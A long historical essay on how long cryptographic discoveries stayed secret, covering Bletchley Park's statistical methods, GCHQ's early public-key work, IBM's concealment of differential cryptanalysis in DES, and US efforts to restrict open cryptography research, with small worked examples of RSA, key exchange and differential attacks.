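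GCHQ released two of Turing's wartime papers in 2012, about seventy years after he wrote them, but this does not mean that his mathematics was secret for all that time. In one of them, Turing supposes that Hitler is 52, which dates it to 1941 or early 1942. The National Archives' *Alan Turing wartime research papers released by GCHQ* says that GCHQ had kept the papers "because of continuing sensitivity". A GCHQ mathematician told BBC News, in *Alan Turing papers on code breaking released by GCHQ*, that the agency had now "squeezed the juice" out of them. The head of the Bletchley Park museum told The Huffington Post that the techniques had been relevant to codebreakers until very recently.

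Some of the mathematics was older than the war. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the logarithm of a Bayes factor in 1878 and called it weight of evidence. In 1922 the American cryptologist William Friedman described how to count matches between two texts. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) mentions both men and says he believes Turing devised the matching test independently. The US National Security Agency did not approve a 1935 edition of Friedman's work for release until 2014, so a late release date is poor evidence that anything in a document was still secret.

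Others also found the sequential method during the war. Good remembered telling George Barnard about it in confidence and learning that Barnard was already using essentially the same method to inspect products. Zabell dates the conversation to 1941 or 1942, though Barnard had no memory of it. If that date is right, Bletchley alone had the method for three years at most, and Barnard had the idea before Wald.

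Even within Bletchley Park, two teams may have found the scoring system separately. From 1943 Edward Simpson led a group working on the main Japanese naval cipher. Like the Enigma team, his group turned Bayes factors into logarithms and rounded them to whole numbers so that staff without mathematical training could add them up. Simpson writes that he knew nothing of the Enigma team's work at the time, because security rules kept the teams apart. But the discovery may not have been fully independent, since Good says that Simpson got another idea, the rate at which letters repeat, from Turing.

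After the war Good published much of the statistical work. His 1950 book has a chapter on weight of evidence and mentions Turing's suggestion of borrowing the decibel from acoustics, but it does not mention Banbury. When *Biometrika* published his 1953 paper, it departed from its usual practice by omitting his affiliation, GCHQ. Even the scoring of repeated letters, a central part of Banburismus, was in print in an extended form in 1973, a year before the public heard of Ultra.

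It therefore took roughly ten years for the general idea of weight of evidence to reach print, twelve for Good–Turing estimation and more than thirty for the scoring of repeats. Good–Turing estimation is the best example of a method known only at Bletchley Park, since neither Good nor Zabell mentions an outsider who found it before 1953. Secrecy caused only part of the delay. Good complained that the wartime authorities had treated everything as classified, "from Hollerith cards to sequential statistics", and that this attitude faded slowly. He also waited until it was clear that Turing, by then busy with computers, was not going to publish. The book was ready in 1948, but Cambridge University Press had turned it down.

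The use of these ideas against particular ciphers did stay secret for decades. GCHQ may have had good reasons to withhold Turing's papers, which also show how to attack several classical types of cipher and how to organise the calculations. But agencies often keep documents secret long after their contents are public. Good wrote a paper on Bayes factors for an internal National Security Agency journal in 1965. The agency released it only on appeal, in 2011, although according to Zabell its results had been public for more than thirty years.

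### What the secrecy protected

In wartime, the most important secret was that Bletchley Park was succeeding. The Germans might still have trusted Enigma after reading all of Turing's statistics, but they would have changed something if they had known that Britain was reading their messages. A small change, such as giving all the wheels the same turnover point, could have removed the weakness that Banburismus relied on. Good told Banks it was fortunate that a captured U-boat sank while under tow, because if the Germans had learned of the capture, they would have assumed that Britain had the keys and printed new ones.

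Some procedures depended only on the habits of German operators. Good–Turing estimation became less useful against the navy's tables as operators crossed off the popular groups in their books. On a night shift, Good noticed that the filler letters operators were supposed to choose haphazardly were not random either, and that about twenty messages were enough to show which table was in use. This became the regular method. Unlike Turing's formula, it could have been defeated by a single instruction to the operators.

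These dangers ended with the war, so they don't explain the next 29 years of secrecy. One explanation is that other countries went on using similar machines. According to *Postwar disclosures* (2009), an anonymous blog essay, the historian David Kahn noted in 1974 that Britain had collected Enigma machines after the war. In the usual version of the story, Britain passed them to other governments and then read those governments' messages. That would have been an excellent reason for silence, but the evidence for it here is thin.

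Britain was also reluctant to admit whose messages it had read in peacetime. *The secrets Whitehall will not reveal*, a 1977 newspaper article, complained that the government was releasing German messages from 1941 while withholding Russian ones from 1921. The older messages probably did not reveal the more sensitive technique. The article's explanation was that officials could accept breaking an enemy's codes in wartime but could not bring themselves to admit doing it in peacetime.

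The secret held even though Bletchley Park had more than 7,000 staff at its peak, a great many of whom knew part of it. If a staff of that size had an even chance of keeping the secret for 29 years, the survival formula implies a leak rate of about 3.4 in a million per person per year, close to the lowest rates that Grimes estimated from exposed scandals. The staff figure includes typists and machine operators who knew very little. The naval Enigma section had just over a hundred people, and few of them would have understood the statistics.

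Former staff were also legally bound to secrecy after the war, even once Winterbotham's book had appeared. Hansard (1974) records a minister telling Parliament in December 1974 that the Official Secrets Act still applied to them. Gordon Welchman, who had run the section working on army and air force Enigma, published a technical account in 1982 without getting it approved first, and lost his security clearance. It was harder for Britain to restrain Bertrand, a Frenchman writing in France.

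Few outsiders were looking for the secret, either. Kahn's *The Codebreakers*, a long history published in 1967, has a chapter on how the United States broke a Japanese cipher but nothing about Bletchley Park. When Winterbotham's book appeared, Kahn called its subject the greatest secret of the war after the atom bomb. Banburismus was useful only to people with naval Enigma messages to break, so no competitor had a reason to reinvent it.

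### The cost to statistics and computing

Good spent the postwar decades defending Bayesian statistics, the approach that starts from prior odds and updates them, when leading statisticians such as R. A. Fisher rejected it. At a conference in 1971, Zabell saw an audience member attack Good on the grounds that Bayesian methods had no practical use, and Good could not reply that they had helped to break Enigma. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists the secrecy of the wartime work and his dislike of showmanship as the two reasons he never got the recognition he deserved.

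The ideas still spread. *The Times* credited the 1950 book with giving Bayesian statistics an important boost, and Good–Turing estimation has a large literature. Simpson turned the repeat rate into a measure of diversity that bears his name. Good also used the discrete Fourier transform, which he had learned about from Turing, in about twenty publications. But Bayesians lacked their most impressive example until the 1970s. It might have won over some practical statisticians, but Fisher's objections were largely philosophical, and success against a cipher machine would not have answered them.

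In computing, the secrecy hid Colossus, a working machine. The first one began operating in February 1944 with about 1,600 electronic valves, and later versions had about 2,500. Most engineers thought a machine with so many valves would break down constantly, but Tommy Flowers, who designed Colossus, knew that valves rarely fail if they are left on. After the war, Churchill had most of the machines destroyed, and Flowers returned to telephone research without public recognition.

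Some of the codebreakers could use what they had learned in later work without saying where they had learned it. Max Newman, who had led the machine attack on Tunny, obtained a grant to build a computer at Manchester University and recruited Good and later Turing. British engineers outside this group lost more from the secrecy, but only until February 1946, when the US Army unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 valves, and showed publicly that such machines could work.

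## Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, discovered twice

Unlike Banburismus, public-key cryptography solved a problem that outsiders also had. By the 1970s businesses were sending data between computers and wanted to protect it, so academics began to work on the same problems as government cryptographers. Between 1970 and 1974, three people at GCHQ worked out how to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics had the same ideas by April 1977, but GCHQ did not disclose its earlier work until December 1997.

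### The problem of sharing keys

In an ordinary cipher the sender and the recipient use the same key, so one of them has to get it to the other without anyone intercepting it. The work grows quickly with the size of the network. If every pair among 1,000 users needs its own key, 499,500 keys have to be made and delivered. James Ellis, who worked for the part of GCHQ that protects the British government's own communications, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that distributing keys was a problem for the armed forces by the 1960s.

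Public-key encryption gives each user a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the public key to a padlock that Bob leaves at every post office. Anyone can lock a box with it, but only Bob can open the box. A network of 1,000 users needs 1,000 pairs of keys, and users never have to send their private keys to each other.

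### Ellis's proof that it was possible

Ellis had assumed, like everyone else, that this could not be done. If the recipient can read a message and an eavesdropper can't, the recipient must know something that the eavesdropper doesn't, and it seemed obvious that the sender had to know it too.

He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone Laboratories report from October 1944 about secret telephone calls. In the scheme it described, the listener added noise to the line while the other person spoke. An eavesdropper heard the noise too, but the listener could subtract it because he had made it. The speaker needed no key because the listener did the encryption.

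One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether written messages could work in the same way, and found a proof within minutes. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) describes three enormous hypothetical tables that everyone owns, including the eavesdropper. The first lists a scrambled number *x* for every possible key *k*. The second contains a codebook for each *x*, used to turn messages into code numbers. The third contains the same codebooks, arranged for decoding and filed under *k* instead of *x*.

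The recipient picks *k* at random, looks up *x* in the first table and sends *x* to the sender. The sender encodes the message with codebook *x* and sends back the code number. The recipient then looks up that number under *k* in the third table to recover the message.

The eavesdropper, who has seen *x* and the code number, could look for the message in codebook *x*, but its code numbers are in random order, so he would have to search the whole book. The third table would immediately give the message to anyone who knew *k*, but finding *k* requires searching the whole first table. If the keys and messages are 100 bits long, either search covers about 10<sup>30</sup> entries.

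Ellis knew that nobody could build such tables. But every cipher machine is equivalent to some table, so he could hope that a practical machine would have the same properties. He had at least shown that no simple principle ruled this out.

GCHQ's chief mathematician had already considered the idea in 1969. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) reports that he saw no objection in principle but couldn't think of a way to implement it. Several more studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful.

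### Cocks's method and RSA

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's problem, describing it as a search for a mathematical function that was easy to do and hard to undo. Cocks thought about it at home that evening and had the basis of a method overnight. He said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried and failed.

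Cocks chose multiplication as his function. A computer can easily multiply two large primes, but nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November, describes a special case of the system that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found at MIT in 1977, now called RSA after their initials.

RSA is easiest to follow with tiny numbers. The recipient chooses the primes *p* = 3 and *q* = 11 and multiplies them to get *n* = 33. The recipient also calculates (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 20 and picks two exponents, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, whose product is one more than a multiple of 20. The public key is *n* and *e*, while *d* stays private. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the power *e*, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The recipient does the same with *d*:

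$$4^3 = 64 \equiv 31 \pmod{33}, \qquad 31^7 \equiv (-2)^7 = -128 \equiv 4 \pmod{33}$$

The second calculation replaces 31 with −2, which gives the same remainder because the two numbers differ by 33. Together, the two steps raise the message to the power 21. When the powers of a number are divided by 33, the remainders repeat every 20 powers, so the 21st power gives the original message again. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate *d* just as the recipient did, so real users choose primes hundreds of digits long.

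Cocks used *n* itself as the public exponent. The sender would raise 4 to the power 33, which also happens to give 31 with these primes. He decrypted in two smaller calculations, one for each prime. 31<sup>7</sup> leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and 31 leaves 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 33 that fits both is 4. Ellis considered the differences between the two systems superficial.

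### Williamson's key exchange

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks, also worked at GCHQ. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), dated 21 January, describes a method in which the sender and recipient each add a layer of encryption and then remove their own. The exchange takes three transmissions, like sending a box back and forth with two padlocks on it.

By the autumn he had a simpler method, which lets two people create a shared key for use in an ordinary cipher. Suppose they agree publicly to use powers of 3 and to keep only the remainder on division by 17. One secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 3<sup>6</sup>, which is 15. The other secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3<sup>7</sup>, which is 11. The first person raises 11 to the power 6, the second raises 15 to the power 7, and both get the same remainder, 8, as their key. An eavesdropper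 sees 15 and 11 but needs one of the secret exponents, and for large numbers nobody knows a fast way to calculate them.

Williamson did not write this up until 10 August 1976. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), he says he delayed partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory". He had no proof that his earlier method was secure, though he admitted there was none for ordinary ciphers either.

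### The discoveries outside

In the autumn of 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a cruder way for strangers to agree on a key. One person sends a million puzzles, each of which takes moderate effort to solve and contains a key and a serial number. The other solves one at random and sends back its serial number, so both now know which key to use. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle contains that serial number and would have to solve about half a million to find it.

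At about the same time, Whitfield Diffie was travelling around the United States to talk to anyone who could help him with cryptography. Nextgov's *How the Encryption Revolution Almost Didn't Happen* (2014) describes how he ended up at Stanford with Martin Hellman, whom Merkle later joined as a student. Diffie and Hellman presented public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976, but without a working method. Ellis remarked that they were where he had started in 1969. Patrick Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that Ellis wrote in July that the pair had little idea how to find the functions they needed.

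Ellis was wrong about this. In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", which contained the key exchange Williamson had already found. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman then looked for a way to carry out the paper's other proposal, public-key encryption, and described their method, RSA, in a report dated 4 April 1977. GCHQ had taken almost four years to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's method, while the academics took ten months from the June conference. But Cocks had needed only an evening, so GCHQ might have had the method in 1970 if someone had explained the problem to the right number theorist.

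### How long GCHQ was alone

| Idea | GCHQ had it | First outsiders had it | Exclusive period | Official secrecy period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages without a shared key, in principle | January 1970 | Autumn 1974 (Merkle) | Just under 5 years | Almost 28 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Key exchange using powers | Autumn 1974 | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | Under 2 years | 23 years |

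The official period was therefore roughly six times the exclusive period for Ellis's idea, seven times for Cocks's and more than ten times for Williamson's. If Merkle's puzzles seem too different from Ellis's idea to count, the exclusive period for Ellis's idea lasts nearly six and a half years, until Diffie and Hellman's conference paper. They probably had the idea some months before the conference, which would make the period slightly shorter. Cocks dates the paper to January 1976, perhaps from an early draft.

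The figure for GCHQ's lead on the key exchange is the least certain. The autumn 1974 date comes from a talk Cocks gave 34 years later. Williamson's own note is from August 1976, two months after the journal received Diffie and Hellman's manuscript on 3 June, so going by the written evidence alone, GCHQ had no lead.

Later accounts disagree about credit and some of the other dates. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 factoring system, but the original paper is by Cocks. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) dates Ellis's proof to 1960 and its release to 1 December 1997. Two messages to a cryptography mailing list, *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze, 1997) and *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997), show people discovering Ellis's history on the web on 16 December.

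Some historians initially doubted that the papers were authentic. In *Going to war over prime numbers*, the journalist Duncan Campbell (1999) quotes Judith Field of the British Society for the History of Mathematics, who complained that GCHQ had released only electronic versions, which it could have altered. In 2016 GCHQ's director published a facsimile of Ellis's 1970 report. Bomgardner summarises an NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976, in which Andrew Arenth traced the use of powers to Williamson's secret paper of 1974 and concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer". The NSA had therefore recorded GCHQ's priority two decades before either agency could gain any reputation from it.

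### Whether the outsiders had hints

GCHQ had shared Cocks's idea with its allies, so some Americans knew of it while Diffie was travelling the country asking questions. A hint could easily have reached him, but nobody seems to have found evidence that one did.

The best evidence against a leak comes from NSA, which considered the key exchange classified and was furious to see it in print. The agency soon pressured academic cryptographers to stop publishing, and an accusation of leaking would have helped its case. Yet the journalist Henry Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that NSA acknowledged Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. NSA had even reviewed and approved the grant application that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to an internal history, the proposal was too general for the agency to have "spot[ted] the threat".

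The order of the discoveries also makes a leak of the actual methods unlikely. GCHQ found the factoring method before the key exchange, while the academics found the key exchange first. If someone had told Diffie about either one, he and Hellman would probably not have gone to a conference in June 1976 without a method. Diffie and Hellman also thought of digital signatures, which do not appear in the GCHQ papers, and Ellis says that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated an encryption scheme that Merkle and Hellman published soon afterwards.

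None of this rules out a vaguer hint that the problem was worth working on, since such a hint would have left no trace in the mathematics. But the academics had their own reason to work on it. Hellman could see that computers and communications were merging and businesses would need encryption. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA's director in 1977, visited California to find out why the academics were so interested and learned that they were working on a problem his agency had not yet noticed. In 1999 Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made a parallel invention.

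### What secrecy gained GCHQ

GCHQ seriously considered using public-key encryption but decided it was too expensive, a judgement Cocks still thinks was correct. It would have needed special hardware, and even with that it would have been very slow. Ellis had wanted to save money on delivering keys, so an expensive replacement was no use. The staff also worried about authentication, or how to tell who had really sent a message, and debated whether to patent the method.

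An internal NSA lecture from 1981 lists other drawbacks. A sender could not decrypt a message to check it for mistakes, and an enemy who obtained someone's private key could read every message ever sent to that person. Users would have to change their keys fairly often, so some of the old work of replacing keys would return.

Schneier, a cryptographer, argues that GCHQ discovered the mathematics but never understood why it mattered. Armies can distribute keys through their chain of command, and soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. In his view, the British therefore did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and digital signatures never occurred to them.

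He is wrong about the keys. Ellis's 1970 report begins with the burden of sending secret information in advance, and it names setting keys remotely as "one very profitable use". The criticism about signatures is much stronger. The owner of a private key signs a message by applying that key first. In the RSA example, the owner raises the message 4 to the power 7, which leaves 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the public power 3 and get 4 again, which shows that the signer knew the private exponent. Cocks's mathematics would have allowed such signatures in 1973, and they bear directly on the authentication problem that worried his colleagues. According to Cocks, the solution came with Diffie and Hellman's first paper.

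Campbell blames isolation. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he needed help from someone who knew more number theory and that he lacked the background to follow recent work on computational complexity. An academic could have asked experts anywhere. Campbell also reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and immediately started work on them. By 1986 RSA was running in monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site.

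The academics' inventions were also slow to reach practical use, which supports GCHQ's defence that the computers of the 1970s were not good enough. Even with the methods in print, experimental hardware appeared only in about 1980 and commercial products in about 1985. But Williamson's note suggests that GCHQ could have done something sooner. He guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, and he thought that the technology of the day was adequate. Five minutes is far too slow for encrypting messages but might have been acceptable for replacing a courier once a day on a few important links. GCHQ seems to have been right that the method could not yet save money across a whole network, but to have overlooked this more limited use.

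Secrecy gave GCHQ little protection, because public-key systems follow Kerckhoffs's principle and stay secure even when the method is known. It did delay foreign governments from using the method to make their own messages harder to read. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler feared such use, and worried even more that the world was learning about cryptography in general. But a few years' delay was probably worth very little, because other governments would have had the same slow computers as GCHQ. Inman also later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign use of encryption had grown much more slowly than he had expected.

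### Twenty-one years of silence

From November 1976 anyone could read about the key exchange in a library, so GCHQ was now hiding only its own history. LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists* says the motive was to conceal how closely GCHQ worked with NSA. That may have been part of the reason, but the agency published almost nothing, so it hardly needed a special reason for secrecy. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) admitted that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share" with academics.

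The secret leaked anyway. In the early 1980s Diffie heard that Inman had claimed NSA discovered public-key methods first. Nobody has substantiated this, and NSA may have learned of them from GCHQ. By September 1982 Diffie knew enough to visit Ellis in Cheltenham. Ellis had put him off several times, and NSA had warned that Diffie was looking for "snippets of information". They went to a pub, where Diffie asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption. According to Ellis's classified memo, he replied that Diffie had invented it, and asked who had said otherwise.

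Ellis wrote his history of the work in 1987, and GCHQ kept it secret for ten years. He died on 25 November 1997, three weeks before it was published. By then academics had been asking Cocks awkward questions for years. Cocks was about to give a talk in Cirencester on a new public-key idea, and GCHQ declassified the old work because someone in the audience was bound to ask whether he had helped to invent public-key cryptography.

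## Differential cryptanalysis and the attempt to restrain open cryptography research

While GCHQ and the academics were separately inventing public-key cryptography, a team at IBM was using a powerful attack on ordinary ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*, to strengthen a cipher of its own. That cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and which banks also used widely. The government published the whole cipher, but IBM kept the attack secret, and outsiders took about 14 years to find it. Meanwhile, NSA was trying to stop academics from publishing their own discoveries, with much less success.

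### How the attack works

Many ciphers contain a fixed, public table, called an *S-box*, that replaces one small group of bits with another. This one is much smaller than those in DES:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 011 | 110 | 000 | 101 | 001 | 010 | 111 | 100 |

Suppose a toy cipher combines a three-bit message with a secret key, looks up the result in the table, and combines the output with a second secret key. It combines bits using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ.

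An attacker who sees one message and its encrypted form can't tell which table entry the cipher used, because the keys hide both the input and the output. But suppose the attacker can get the cipher to encrypt two chosen messages, 000 and 001. The first key flips the same bits in both, so the inputs to the table still differ only in the last bit. The second key likewise flips the same bits in both outputs, so the difference between them doesn't change. The attacker therefore knows how the table's inputs differ and can see how its outputs differ.

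In this table, two inputs that differ only in the last bit give outputs that differ by 101 if the inputs begin with 0, and by 011 if they begin with 1. If the attacker sees 011, the inputs began with 1. The messages began with 0, so the first bit of the key must be 1.

The attacker then compares the messages 000 and 100. Now each possible pair of inputs gives a different output difference. If the difference is 111, the inputs were 010 and 110, so the last two bits of the key are 10. The attacker has now found the whole first key, 110, using three chosen messages, and can work out the second key from any one of them.

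DES is much harder to attack. It encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, and it passes the message through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, in each of 16 rounds. The attacker sees only the final result and has to guess how a difference between two messages passes through the earlier rounds. These guesses are sometimes right because the tables are uneven. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference, when an even spread would be 2. If two messages come out with the predicted difference, the attacker assumes the guess was right and works out the key from there. Some pairs match by accident, but the correct ones repeatedly give the same key.

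Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, describes the most promising pattern for an attacker. Differences enter three neighbouring S-boxes and all three give a zero output difference, with chances of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32. No difference enters the next round's S-boxes, and then the pattern repeats. The attacker can avoid predicting some rounds at the beginning and end, which leaves 12, so the differences must disappear in this way six times:

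$$\left(\frac{7}{32}\times\frac{4}{32}\times\frac{5}{32}\right)^6 \approx \frac{1}{1.6\times 10^{14}}$$

This matches the estimate by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir that the attack requires about 160 trillion chosen messages.

### How IBM protected DES and kept quiet

The IBM team, which included Coppersmith, knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The team chose the S-boxes to resist it. One rule required that changing a single input bit change at least two output bits, which spreads a small difference into more S-boxes in the next round. Another required that, of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, no more than 8 produce the same output difference.

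Another rule dealt with the three-box pattern. Under the general limit alone, the pattern could have held with a probability as high as 1 in 64 every two rounds, and an attacker would have needed only about 70 billion messages. The team reduced the probability to 1 in 234, so the attack required over 2,000 times as many messages.

IBM did not publish the design rules for DES. After discussions with NSA, it concluded that they would reveal differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many other ciphers, and so weaken the American advantage over other countries. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) describes a September 1977 workshop where critics complained that they could not fully assess DES without the rules. IBM replied that NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that NSA had asked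 it not to discuss this publicly.

Many people suspected that the S-boxes in DES contained a trap door that would let NSA read messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that NSA had indirectly helped develop the S-boxes but had not tampered with the cipher's design. In 1994 Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had kept the cipher's strengths secret.

The key length gave better reason for suspicion. NSA wanted to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56, according to the agency's internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made trying every key 256 times easier. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day. NSA had therefore accepted a cipher that resisted shortcuts but was open to an attack that only a rich organisation could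 afford. Inman, the agency's former director, later acknowledged that NSA had wanted a cipher strong enough to stop anyone except a country making a dedicated effort.

### How long outsiders took to find the attack

IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to design the published S-boxes, so everyone who used DES was protected without knowing about the attack. Someone who did know about it could easily have confirmed that the designers knew too, because each S-box has only 2,016 pairs of inputs. A computer could have listed the differences for every pair and shown that they obeyed strict limits.

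Working backwards from the tables to the attack was much harder. In 1976 a group that included Diffie, Hellman and Merkle worked out several of the design rules from the tables but did not publish the attack that the rules were meant to prevent. Some of the rules concern differences between pairs of inputs, which in hindsight was a strong hint. But a rule that a small change in the input must cause a larger change in the output also looks like ordinary good design.

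In 1988, Bert den Boer published the first attack that used some of the same ideas, breaking a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began their work that year. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers.

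Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, could break eight rounds of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, one short of the full cipher. Extending it to all 16 rounds required more than a million gigabytes of chosen text encrypted on a machine that held the secret key, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Murphy's attack on four-round FEAL needed 20 chosen messages. FEAL was weaker partly because it had fewer rounds and partly because its designers had no warning of this kind of attack.

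The exclusive period lasted about 14 years, from 1974 to 1988, or 16 if it ended with publication in 1990. Official secrecy lasted 20 years, until Coppersmith's paper. These are minimums, because he says only that the team knew the attack "as early as 1974". The two periods are much closer in length than GCHQ's were. Once the attack was public, there was little left to protect, and IBM could answer the rumours about a trap door.

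NSA may already have known the attack when IBM found it. If so, IBM was the first outsider to discover it, and NSA's exclusive knowledge of it had ended by 1974. The agency could still keep the method from everyone else because IBM agreed to stay silent.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography, partly because few people were looking for it. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that as late as 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. There were also few people at IBM who could leak it. Coppersmith names ten developers, and at the earlier example's leak rate of 0.002 per person per year, ten people would keep a secret for a median of about 35 years. The consultants and NSA staff who knew would shorten this, but nobody has published how many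 there were.

### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1990 Biham and Shamir's work inspired Mitsuru Matsui, a cryptographer at Mitsubishi Electric, to look for another attack. In 1993 he published *linear cryptanalysis*, which uses relations between particular input and output bits. In the small table above, XORing the three output bits always gives the first input bit. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form therefore learns a relation between bits of the two keys. The relations in DES hold slightly more or slightly less than half the time, so the attacker needs a great many messages.

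Linear cryptanalysis requires less text than the differential attack, and the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. In 1994 Matsui used it to break DES in an experiment that took twelve workstations 50 days. Coppersmith, writing before that experiment, thought that collecting enough text from a real target would still be harder than trying every key.

The IBM team seems not to have foreseen this attack. It had a rule that no single output bit should be too close to an XOR of input bits. The small table above does as well on this rule as any three-bit table can, since no output bit follows such a relation in more than six of the eight cases. But the XOR of all three output bits follows one in all eight. A stronger rule would have covered combinations of output bits, but as far as Coppersmith could recall, it was not among the design criteria. The weaker rule still gave DES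 some protection.

He was speaking only for IBM, and NSA may have known more, so the exclusive period for linear cryptanalysis can't be calculated. But IBM had apparently known about differential cryptanalysis for 16 years without finding linear cryptanalysis, whereas Matsui found it within about three years of reading the published work. Publishing a method can therefore also shorten the time that related methods stay secret.

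### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's work. Meyer, a member, warned that publishing and presenting papers on cryptography could break the laws on exporting weapons. Reporters soon discovered that he worked for NSA, though the Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own.

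Hellman was due to present work with two of his students at a conference in October. Stanford's lawyer told him that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him, but that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak, so they stood on stage while Hellman gave their papers. The government took no action. The letter did not stop any papers, and it brought the research national press coverage.

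In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas, but thought a narrower system of review might be lawful. This did little to reassure researchers, because the government did not make the opinion public until a House subcommittee obtained it in 1980.

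The government had clearer powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The order applies even if the inventor has never worked for the government or received its funding, and violating it can lead to two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can seek compensation, but *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders.

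A patent application can reveal much more than the product. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's special ship paint and defy them to analyse and copy it within a reasonable time. But the patent application, he said, was a book that "tells the complete story".

In April 1978, at NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted the order in June after protests and wide press coverage. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in print. He had personally approved a second order, on a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle, because his reviewers disagreed and he preferred to "err on the side of national security". That order ended in October.

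Inman also said there would have been no question of an order if Davida had published in a journal. The Act therefore had little effect on academics who wanted credit for an idea and did not need a patent. It worked better for the government's own inventions. In 1980 NSA had seven orders in force, six of them on cipher inventions from the 1930s, including four by William Friedman.

The Act is still in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports, from Patent Office figures, that 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, 356 of them new. NSA requested only two of the new orders, after requesting none in the previous four years. None of the new orders applied to private inventors, compared with 25 the year before.

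### Information that is born secret

Inman wanted rules closer to those for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing nuclear material and using it for power. Such information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government releases it. People call this information "born secret" or "born classified". The rule can apply to a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

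A Senate committee acknowledged in 1946 that this could give only temporary protection, since other nations "can and will discover" the same facts of nature. During the war, secrecy had itself drawn attention to American fission research. In April 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through foreign journals and noticed that the leading American researchers no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the United States was working on fission in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

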